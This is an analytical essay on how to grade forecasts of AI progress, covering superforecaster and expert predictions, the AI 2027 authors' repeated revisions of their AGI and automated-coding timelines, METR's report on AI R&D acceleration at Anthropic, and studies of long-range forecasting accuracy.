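The LEAP figure comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and the next one from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question that only 17 people had answered. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) gives the superforecasters' 5% as an example of how methods that work in other fields seem to fail for AI. Todd's own estimate, which he calls "woefully off", was 7% by December 2027.

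The superforecasters' 5% covered only the rest of 2026, so they were less pessimistic than it suggests. If the chance stayed at 5% for each period of about half a year, the median date would be around 2033, some twenty years earlier than the survey's date. A forecaster can be wrong about the next few months and still be much closer to the truth than most experts, and grading only whether the event happened in 2026 hides this.

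Forecasts that something will not happen can be right every year until it happens, with little warning beforehand. In August 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had solved no problems in the two hardest categories that Epoch AI tracks, "Major Advance" and "Breakthrough". Anyone who had forecast each year that AI would not solve a Millennium problem had been right every time until then, but was proved wrong a few weeks later. Lunt gives the older example of the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who dismissed heavier-than-air flight in 1902, the year before the Wright brothers flew.

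Suppose someone had given AI a 30% chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2026, against the superforecasters' 5%. The solution favors that person by 6 to 1, but if 2026 had passed without one, that would have favored the superforecasters by less than 1.4 to 1. The solution also counts against the forecast of Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, who had agreed that AI would not make important breakthroughs by the end of 2027. It therefore can't simply be credited to the fast view in AI 2027.

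Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted, in July 2025, AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of large language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". If Marcus would have given it a 1% chance and Schmidt 50%, the outcome favors Schmidt by 50 to 1. These percentages are guesses, but it is hard to read "fantasy" as meaning much more than 1%. Marcus was dismissing only that forecast, so his error counts much more against his judgment of what AI can do in mathematics than against his doubts about AI's reliability or profits.

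### Whether quiet years should reduce alarm

After AI 2027 came out, some people who had followed the debate for years argued that a quiet 2027 or 2028 should make everyone calmer. If disaster is still supposedly a few years away by then, they said, people whose alarm came from this kind of reasoning should re-examine it. They also worried that repeated alarms exhaust people, and that the public will treat a 10% chance of disaster as either zero or a certainty. Lunt has a similar concern about how people will react in 2028 if almost nothing in the scenario has happened.

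One reply was that someone whose median forecast is 2030 to 2032 already expects 2028 to arrive without the event. That person should still think there may be only a few years left, unless whatever prevented the event earlier also blocks later progress. This reply is correct but limited. If someone gave the event a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and it doesn't happen, the evidence favors a rival forecaster by at most 1.11 to 1, and dismissing all their other forecasts because of it would be a mistake.

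Years without the event should still reduce alarm a little. A reader might be evenly split between two views that each give the event a constant chance per year, one with a median of 3 years and the other with a median of 50. This reader would initially see an 11% chance of the event arriving in the coming year. That chance would fall to 9% after two years without the event and to about 3% after ten. Becoming completely calm after two years would be an overreaction, but staying just as alarmed after ten would mean ignoring a lot of evidence.

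Lunt expects a much later date but doesn't think this changes what people should do about AI safety. Lunt compares it to learning that someone will shoot you in 15 minutes instead of 5, which makes little difference to your behavior. The comparison works less well when the dates are 3 and 50 years away. With 50 years, governments can create institutions and researchers can try approaches that take decades. A person deciding whether to save for retirement should also care about the difference.

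Other events in a year without superhuman AI also count as evidence. The absence of superhuman AI in 2026 favors the 50-year view over the 3-year view by 1.24 to 1, but AI also solved famous mathematics problems that year. If the 3-year view implied a 15% chance of that and the 50-year view 5%, the solutions favor the 3-year view by 3 to 1, and the two results together favor it by about 2.4 to 1. These percentages are also invented, and they apply only if the 50-year view is about slow technical progress, not slow adoption.

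### Forecasters who keep moving the date

A forecaster can honestly move a predicted date back a year every year, even though this looks suspicious. If the event is equally likely to happen in any given year, a median three years away will still be three years away after a year without the event. Those years still count against the forecaster, though readers who look only at the latest forecast will miss this. Ten of them in a row had a probability of only about 10% on these forecasts, against 87% for someone with a 50-year median, which gives the ratio of 8.8 to 1 in the first table.

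Grading only one-year forecasts can miss errors in the same forecaster's longer-range ones. Suppose that every January a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 2% chance of arriving that year and a 50% chance of arriving within five years. If ten years pass without it, someone who grades only the one-year forecasts will find almost nothing wrong, because together they gave that outcome a probability of 0.82. A rival forecast with a constant yearly chance, reaching 50% over 50 years, gave it 0.87, so the ratio in the rival's favor is less than 1.1 to 1. The five-year forecasts gave two consecutive five-year periods without the event a probability of only 0.25, which raises the ratio to about 3.5 to 1.

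The one-year forecasts look good because the forecaster keeps moving the high-probability years later. The first January's forecast put 48% on years two to five, but when each of those years came, the forecaster gave it only 2%. New evidence can justify a change like this once or twice. If the forecaster makes the same change every year, they could have predicted it and should have given a later date from the start. AI 2027 doesn't fit this pattern because its authors have moved their dates both later and earlier.

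Vague wording also lets forecasters on both sides explain away a miss. Someone who predicted AGI by 2027 can later say that AGI meant something less, or that it has already arrived. Someone who predicted that AI would not solve a Millennium problem can say that Alpöge guided the proof, so AI did not solve it alone. That is a reasonable defense for Metaculus forecasters, whose question required the AI to operate independently and a journal to publish the result. The LEAP experts can't use it, because their question also counted substantial assistance from AI.

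## How the AI 2027 authors changed their own dates

During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for AGI several years later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. This could mean that they respond to evidence, or that their forecasts are too loose for any result to count against them. The table lists their medians, most of which the AI Futures Project compiled in January 2026. AC means AI has taken over coding, SAR means it has taken over AI research, and AGI here means TED-AI, which can do almost all intellectual work.

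| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI | about 2070 | – | None recorded |
| Early 2020 | AGI | about 2050 | – | None recorded |
| November 2020 | Point of no return | 2030 | – | None recorded |
| 2021 | AGI | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland suspected that the AI safety field attracts people with early dates |
| July 2022 | AGI | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
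| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | – | Kokotajlo had just joined OpenAI |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4 and other fast progress |
| Mid-2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland was spending time with people who had earlier dates |
| December 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 | Early results from the AI 2027 timeline model |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | The finished timeline model |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and no big jumps in 2025 |
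| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Events slower than the scenario, and a new model |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
| January 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 | The new model |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, better coding agents |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
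| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | – | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In November 2026 the team also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The earliest figures are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave no median, only a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Lifland later guessed that this meant a median of around 2070, though assuming the same chance every year would put it in the early 2060s. The drop from 2050 to 2030 during 2020 is also partly due to a change in what was being forecast, because the 2030 figure is for the point after which people can no longer change the outcome.

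Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. That suggests he was underreacting, since a forecaster who has made full use of the evidence shouldn't usually be able to predict the direction of the next revision.

### The newspapers' comparison

In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, the Daily Mirror, Inc and the Washington Post ran similar stories. They compared 2027, the modal (single most likely) year from AI 2027, with a new median or with a date from the new model.

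Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from about mid-2028 to December 2030, a shift of roughly two and a half years on a like-for-like comparison. Measuring from mid-2027 instead makes the shift a year longer. Some of the papers also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the site was using Lifland's settings by default.

The website's dates came from setting every input to its median, so they were not exactly medians either. The median of all the simulations can be very different. Suppose AGI requires two steps, one after the other, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 10 years. The median for each step is 2 years, so the model gives 4 years with median settings. But the median of the nine equally likely totals is 11 years.

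The newspapers were still right that the dates had moved later. AI Futures Project accepts that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new modal years very prominently. This mistake is also easy to make when a scenario has a year in its name.

### How much of the delay came from time passing

Between April 2025 and January 2026, nine months passed without AGI and Kokotajlo's median moved by about 29 months.

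If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, nine months without it would move the median nine months later, which is about 30% of the shift. But a constant chance would also mean that in April 2025 Kokotajlo gave AGI a 15% chance of arriving by January 2026. That is too high, since at the end of 2025 he put only about 9% on things "going crazy" in the whole of 2026.

If he instead gave AGI a 2% chance of arriving in those nine months, its failure to arrive would move his median to the date by which he had originally given a 51% chance. If his probability around that date was about 12% a year, the extra percentage point adds one month to his median. The passage of time therefore explains about one month of the 29-month shift, and nearly all of the rest was a change of mind. For Lifland, whose median moved about 42 months, even the full nine months would explain only a fifth of the shift.

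In December 2022, Kokotajlo's median forecast put AGI about four and a half years away. By January 2025 his median had fallen to two and a half years, but a year later it was almost five. After three years of rapid progress, he thought AGI was slightly further off than when he joined OpenAI.

The dates moved later even though AI progress had not slowed down. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and around 210 historically. But he had seen good arguments for much faster progress, such as AI completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August, and that hadn't happened. Kokotajlo broadly agreed and moved his median to the end of 2029. Unusually fast progress can be a good reason to move a date later if the forecaster had taken even faster progress seriously.

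### The original timeline model

Lifland's move from 2031 to 2033 came partly from corrections to the model published with AI 2027. That model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. Its simpler version started with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and calculated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters disagreed widely about the length required, with Lifland choosing 10 years and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic choosing a month and a half.

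AI 2027 gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which the time horizon's doubling time shrinks by 10% with each doubling. An outside critic who went through the code in 2025 pointed out that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months no matter where it starts. When someone changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the forecast still peaked in 2026, although its median moved to 2035.

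The critic had several other objections:

- The more complicated version of the model was supposed to use a curve fitted to scores on the machine learning test RE-Bench. The simulation never used that curve. The forecasters entered their own dates for when AI would reach the required score.
- The formula for how much AI speeds up research gave strange results when run backwards. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's effect was 3–30%.
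- METR's data contained only 11 models. The critic fitted two curves to them about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other reached a few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the critic had found real mistakes, and paid a $500 reward. They apologized for the graph with the wrong curve, withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating growth, and accepted that their RE-Bench dates didn't fit well with the rest of the model.

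The AI 2027 authors did not accept that their model was useless. They argued that forecasters have to use judgment to correct a curve that is clearly wrong, such as the critic's unrestricted fit, which put the highest possible RE-Bench score at about 0.5 when known solutions already score 1.0. They also defended the accelerating curve, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. Without any such acceleration, they said, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was significantly less likely but still had more than a 10% chance. The two versions of Lifland's revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030, and gave about a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

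The critic seems right that the model provided little evidence of its own. When forecasters choose the curve, the starting speed and the finishing point, the result mostly reflects what they already believed. But the model did more than restate their beliefs, since Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 largely because of this work. Lifland and Kokotajlo are also right that the alternatives depend on judgment, because even extending METR's trend in a straight line requires someone to decide what time horizon would be enough.

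Later results have favored the critic on the accelerating curve, because time horizons look likely to end 2026 far below the model's central trajectory.

### Earlier dates in 2026

By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had each moved their AC forecasts about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project mentions new models with longer time horizons and the rapid growth of Claude Code, whose annualized revenue reached $2.5 billion within nine months of release. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

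Kokotajlo also changed his mind about how long a horizon AC requires. He lowered it from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. So perhaps a third of his shift came from lowering the requirement, which no measurement required him to do. The change may have been sensible, but it is the kind of choice the critic had complained about.

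In August the team added a method that relies on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. For the simplest version in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts AC in May 2028.

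The forecast date depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4, and their answers over time implied a doubling time of around 3.6 months. With those figures, AC arrives in June 2027. But based on a METR study, Kokotajlo considered an uplift of 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value. With that uplift and his own doubling time, AC arrives in the spring of 2030.

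The team had two other methods, based on time horizons and revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Lifland and his co-authors said this made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they changed their dates again, by much more than in August. Three methods can agree because they are all correct or because the same people chose their inputs.

In the August update, the team also said that the forecasts assume AI progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible". They called this a clarification, but if earlier forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown, the later ones aren't strictly comparable. For example, if SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule that out, its overall chance is 42%. A forecaster who starts assuming no slowdown could therefore report an earlier date without having learned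 anything about AI.

The condition also makes the forecasts harder to grade. In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. If companies partly follow this advice and SAR doesn't arrive in 2027, people will probably disagree about whether the forecast failed. The November forecasts have a similar condition, that there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown". It would help if the team said now what would count as one.

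### METR's report on Anthropic

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the team's minds more than any other evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times.

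METR measured progress on an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

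*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of it. It also warned that the acceleration might not extend beyond well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, to messier work. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

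Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. METR concluded that it found no clear bottlenecks, but readers can't see most of the evidence for this.

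Other details affect how much to rely on METR's judgment. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. The estimate is less solid than a published measurement that anyone can repeat, though none of this suggests that it is wrong.

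### The November forecast

Lifland and colleagues credited AI with a 1.7x speed-up. This roughly matches METR's figures. METR reported a 1.9x speed-up, which is 0.9 above normal, and guessed that 80% of the extra was due to AI. The AI 2027 scenario doesn't reach that speed until about April 2027, five months later.

At the low end of METR's plausible range, progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and the same calculation gives only about 1.24. This would hardly be a surprise, since it is within the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. How surprising the news was therefore depends on where in METR's range the true figure is.

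The team then made new forecasts in several ways. One method kept only the simulations from the team's existing model in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median arrival date for SAR in those simulations was February 2027. But the model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance, so this method discards more than 96% of the simulations. If the model was wrong in some basic way, the remaining simulations may be no better than the rest. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions.

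Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to investigate) put SAR in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's chart of how much research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of uplift gave mid-2028. These methods don't rely on the same model, but most depend on information from one company.

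Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the move towards earlier dates but put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz worried that some people were going too far, but also thought they should have changed their minds months earlier. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, and people inside the companies had been saying similar things for some time.

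This criticism is only partly fair to the August forecast, which came out before that estimate. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report that month had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The acceleration was therefore probably under way in August, but outsiders had less chance to see it.

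Expecting an earlier date also doesn't mean expecting a faster takeoff. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards early automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. The explosion depends on whether AI's improvements to itself would keep accelerating without more computing power.

### Testing for too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a way to tell whether people change their minds too much, without knowing what evidence they saw. It compares two quantities:

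movement = the sum of the squared changes in probability

uncertainty = p × (1 − p), where p is the current probability

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose a person is about to watch two coin tosses and wants to know if both will be heads. The probability starts at 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is heads and the second is tails, the probability rises to 50% and then drops to zero, a movement of 5/16. The average movement over all four possible results is 3/16, which matches the fall in uncertainty because the second toss leaves none. People who keep changing their minds without becoming more certain are probably overreacting.

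Real forecasters do change their forecasts a little too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement in their forecasts than there should have been. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in experiments and in data from betting and financial markets. A team that publishes new dates every few months should be especially careful not to overreact to weak evidence.

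The test doesn't work on dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however wild, could be common for a rational person if there is no limit on how extreme the possible values are. A rational person can also know in advance which way their median might move. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to AGI in 2028 and 40% to AGI in 2050, and will learn next year which is right. Their median is 2028 now, and next year it will either stay there or move to 2050.

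The test requires probabilities given at different times for the same event, such as TED-AI arriving by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's April 2025 median implies a probability of about 55%. A published forecast from early 2026 gave 27%. His April 2026 median suggests about 40%, and the team's November figures suggest roughly 75%. All but the 27% are estimates rather than published probabilities.

These four probabilities have a movement of 0.22, more than three times what the 0.06 fall in uncertainty, from about 0.25 to 0.19, would justify on average. But a single sequence like this can easily happen by chance. For a question that starts at 50% and is eventually settled, Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian's movement will exceed 2.69 less than 5% of the time, and they believe the true cutoff is about 1.31. If Kokotajlo's probability jumped straight from 75% to the answer, his total movement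 would be 0.28 if TED-AI arrived in time and 0.78 if it didn't. Reaching even the lower cutoff would take about six swings as big as the one from 27% to 75%. Because the conditions changed, he also may not have been forecasting exactly the same event throughout.

The 4% figure provides a sharper test, although it tests the team's model rather than the authors' overall judgment. If a model is good, outcomes it gives less than a 4% chance should happen at most one time in 25. If the 1.7 figure is accurate, the August model's forecast was much too low.

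### Loose models and definite forecasts

The complaint that no evidence could count against the team is mostly right about the team's models. Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed the curve, the finishing point and the method, and small changes in the inputs can move the forecast by years. A model like this can be adjusted to fit almost any new evidence, so a good fit gives little reason to trust it.

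It is much less fair to the forecasts they published. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that AC would arrive by April 2030 if companies went as fast as they could. If companies do go that fast and AC hasn't arrived by then, he will have been badly wrong. Lifland's forecast is harder to refute because his 90% date was October 2070. Both also changed their dates in ways that were inconvenient for them. In 2025 they moved the dates later, which invited the headlines about a delay. When they moved them earlier in 2026, they had to admit that a forecast less than three months old had been too slow.

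Kokotajlo's median was 2027 throughout 2023 and 2024, later moved as far back as December 2030, and may now be nearly back to 2027. The 2025 revisions could have made his forecast worse, even if they were reasonable responses to the evidence at the time. If TED-AI arrives by the end of 2028, the result will favor his April 2025 forecast over his early 2026 one by about 2 to 1. If it doesn't, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, the result will favor the later forecast by about 1.6 to 1.

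## Whether accuracy over months carries over to decades

Anyone who treats a good record for 2025 and 2026 as a reason to believe claims about 2050 assumes that forecasting skill carries over to longer horizons. Few researchers have tested this, because a proper test takes decades. The evidence so far comes mainly from one large tournament, a small set of 25-year forecasts about world politics, and several attempts to grade futurists' old predictions.

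### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Some questions had answers within three years, while others ran to 2100. Its aims included finding out whether accurate short-run forecasters hold particular views about the long run, and whether the two groups could persuade each other. The groups had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither moved the other much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

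By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate on them. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

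Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

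The AI questions went differently, because a great deal did change. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
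| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favor of the specialists. But all four results depended on language models improving faster than people expected in 2022, so the true ratio is probably closer to the ratio for a single result, between 2 and 4 to 1. The specialists' forecasts were also poor in absolute terms. They gave each outcome less than a 50% chance, and their figure for the Olympiad was about the same as Christiano's 8%.

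The specialists made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. The specialists expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, which may help explain why the two groups had nearly the same overall accuracy.

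The institute then divided participants into four groups by their short-run accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of the risk of catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A study of this size can't rule out a modest correlation. With 169 people and the usual 5% threshold for significance, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.21, but only about a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.1. Scores on 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill. If half of the variation in those scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs would appear as 0.21 in the data, so the study would have missed it about one time in five.

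Even a correlation of 0.3 between short-range accuracy and beliefs about AI catastrophe would do little to settle the disagreement. If one standard deviation in those beliefs is a factor of ten in the odds, someone one standard deviation better at short-range forecasting would, on average, give odds about double or half the typical participant's, depending on the direction of the correlation. By comparison, the groups in the institute's later study of disagreement about AI differed by a factor of about 200.

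### What a correlation near zero can mean

The tournament compared forecasters' short-range accuracy with their long-range beliefs. It couldn't test whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. Its results therefore don't show that short-range records are useless for judging long-range claims.

A lack of correlation between short-term accuracy and estimates of extinction risk doesn't show whether forecasting skill carries over to decades. The correlation would be zero if skill carried over perfectly but the best forecasters' estimates of the risk were on average the same as everyone else's. It would also be zero if skill didn't carry over at all and accurate forecasters held the same mix of views as inaccurate ones. In either case, giving extra weight to the most accurate participants produces roughly the same estimate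 of the risk as weighting everyone equally, so track records give a reader little help in choosing between the worried and the unworried.

The choice of questions may also have hidden a real link between accuracy about AI and concern about AI. Participants who expect rapid technological change of every kind would score well on AI benchmarks and badly on hydrogen, so their average scores would look ordinary. If these participants also worry more about AI, the overall scores wouldn't reveal the link. The institute's summary doesn't include a separate correlation for the AI questions. That correlation would be more relevant, but also very noisy, because there are only four AI benchmark outcomes and they mostly share a cause.

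The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, and a link between skill and beliefs is harder to find in a group whose members differ little in skill. The large gap in this data was between the participants and the public.

Comparing the two groups on AI alone gives some evidence for the more worried one. Karger and colleagues found that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI, and less wrong about AI progress. But people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely both to enter the field and to worry about it, so the specialists' better forecasts could reflect a correct view about speed without being evidence about whether fast AI is dangerous.

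More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The result will favor the specialists by 9 to 1 if it happens, and the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1 if it doesn't. The 2030 results should also directly test whether the people who did well over three years still do well over eight, though most of the disputed claims about AI cover much longer periods.

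### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

A few forecasts have already run for 25 years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose later work identified the first superforecasters, questioned 13 professionals in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about world politics. They estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether countries would break up or their borders would move. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) graded the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last forecasts came due in 2022.

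Specialists were more accurate than other forecasters about nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). They had no advantage on borders, where they scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. Accuracy fell on both subjects as forecasts extended further into the future, but errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast.

Specialists kept their advantage over generalists in forecasting nuclear proliferation for the full 25 years. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that became a nuclear power than to one that didn't. At 25 years, the figure was 97% for specialists and 89% for generalists, a wider gap than at shorter horizons. For borders, even the five-year figure was only 86%.

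This is the best evidence that forecasting decades ahead is sometimes possible. It also gives some support to the argument from the record, because accuracy lasted longer on the subject where specialists had an advantage at short range. If this holds generally, people who are better than others at forecasting AI over two years may also be better over twenty. But the pattern comes from only two subjects, and Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists with everyone else. They did not test whether the individuals who did best at five years also did best at 25.

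The evidence is also limited, despite the number of forecasts, because only three countries changed their nuclear status: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The forecasts were cumulative, so a forecaster in the 1997 group who predicted Pakistan's tests got credit for them at 5, 10 and 25 years. Some of the apparent long-range skill is therefore one good short-range forecast counted again. Tetlock and colleagues also found that the specialists' lead would have been bigger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

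Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They wanted subjects that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing in 25 years. The expectation that hospitals will take thirty years to reorganize around AI is reasonably similar, since a forecaster can look at how slowly hospitals adopted earlier technologies. An AI takeover is very different, because it has never happened and people who expect one mostly expect the decisive changes to come quickly.

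Studies with shorter horizons don't settle whether accuracy carries over to decades. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that in his earlier research, expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser checked the published scores and found a smaller drop than he had assumed from hearing this claim. His review, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, where he worked, includes a chart from Tetlock's later tournaments. In that chart, ordinary forecasters were about as good as chance a year ahead, while superforecasters were clearly better than chance and about as accurate as they were four months ahead. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline after the first year, but most of the questions in those tournaments ran only one to six months.

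A forum post, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, looked for a decline in accuracy at longer horizons in public forecasting records, but found too many confounding factors to draw a confident conclusion. One problem is that people choose different questions for different horizons. Long-range forecasting could look easy on a site whose users mostly ask long-range questions with obvious answers.

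### Grading the futurists

Muehlhauser mainly wanted to learn from older forecasting exercises that looked ten or more years ahead, and he concluded that very little can be learned from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. For example, a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 could be graded right or wrong depending on whether a chess computer counts. Most gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time had been 50% or 90% confident. Hardly any came with a simple baseline forecast, such as an extrapolated trend, to show how difficult the questions were. He also commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to odd verdicts.

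Dan Luu, a programmer, graded the predictions of well-known futurists, starting from Wikipedia's list so that he wouldn't be choosing the targets himself. Of the eight he describes, he gave percentages to only three: 7% accuracy for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business writer Patrick Dixon. The others' predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future. He then added some people he remembered as having done better, a choice he admits could be biased. Among them, the programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Caplan mostly bet against other people's rash predictions, which is a good way to win bets but needn't involve much insight into what will happen instead.

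Kurzweil is the most relevant of these to AI, because he has predicted accelerating progress for decades and is one of the fast view's best-known forerunners. Estimates of his accuracy vary widely depending on the grader. An article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis counted 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions as right or essentially right, which is 86%. Luu checked the same list and got 7%, so different lists can't explain that gap. They can explain some of the difference from *Assessing Kurzweil*, which used a separate set of predictions about 2009 and called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

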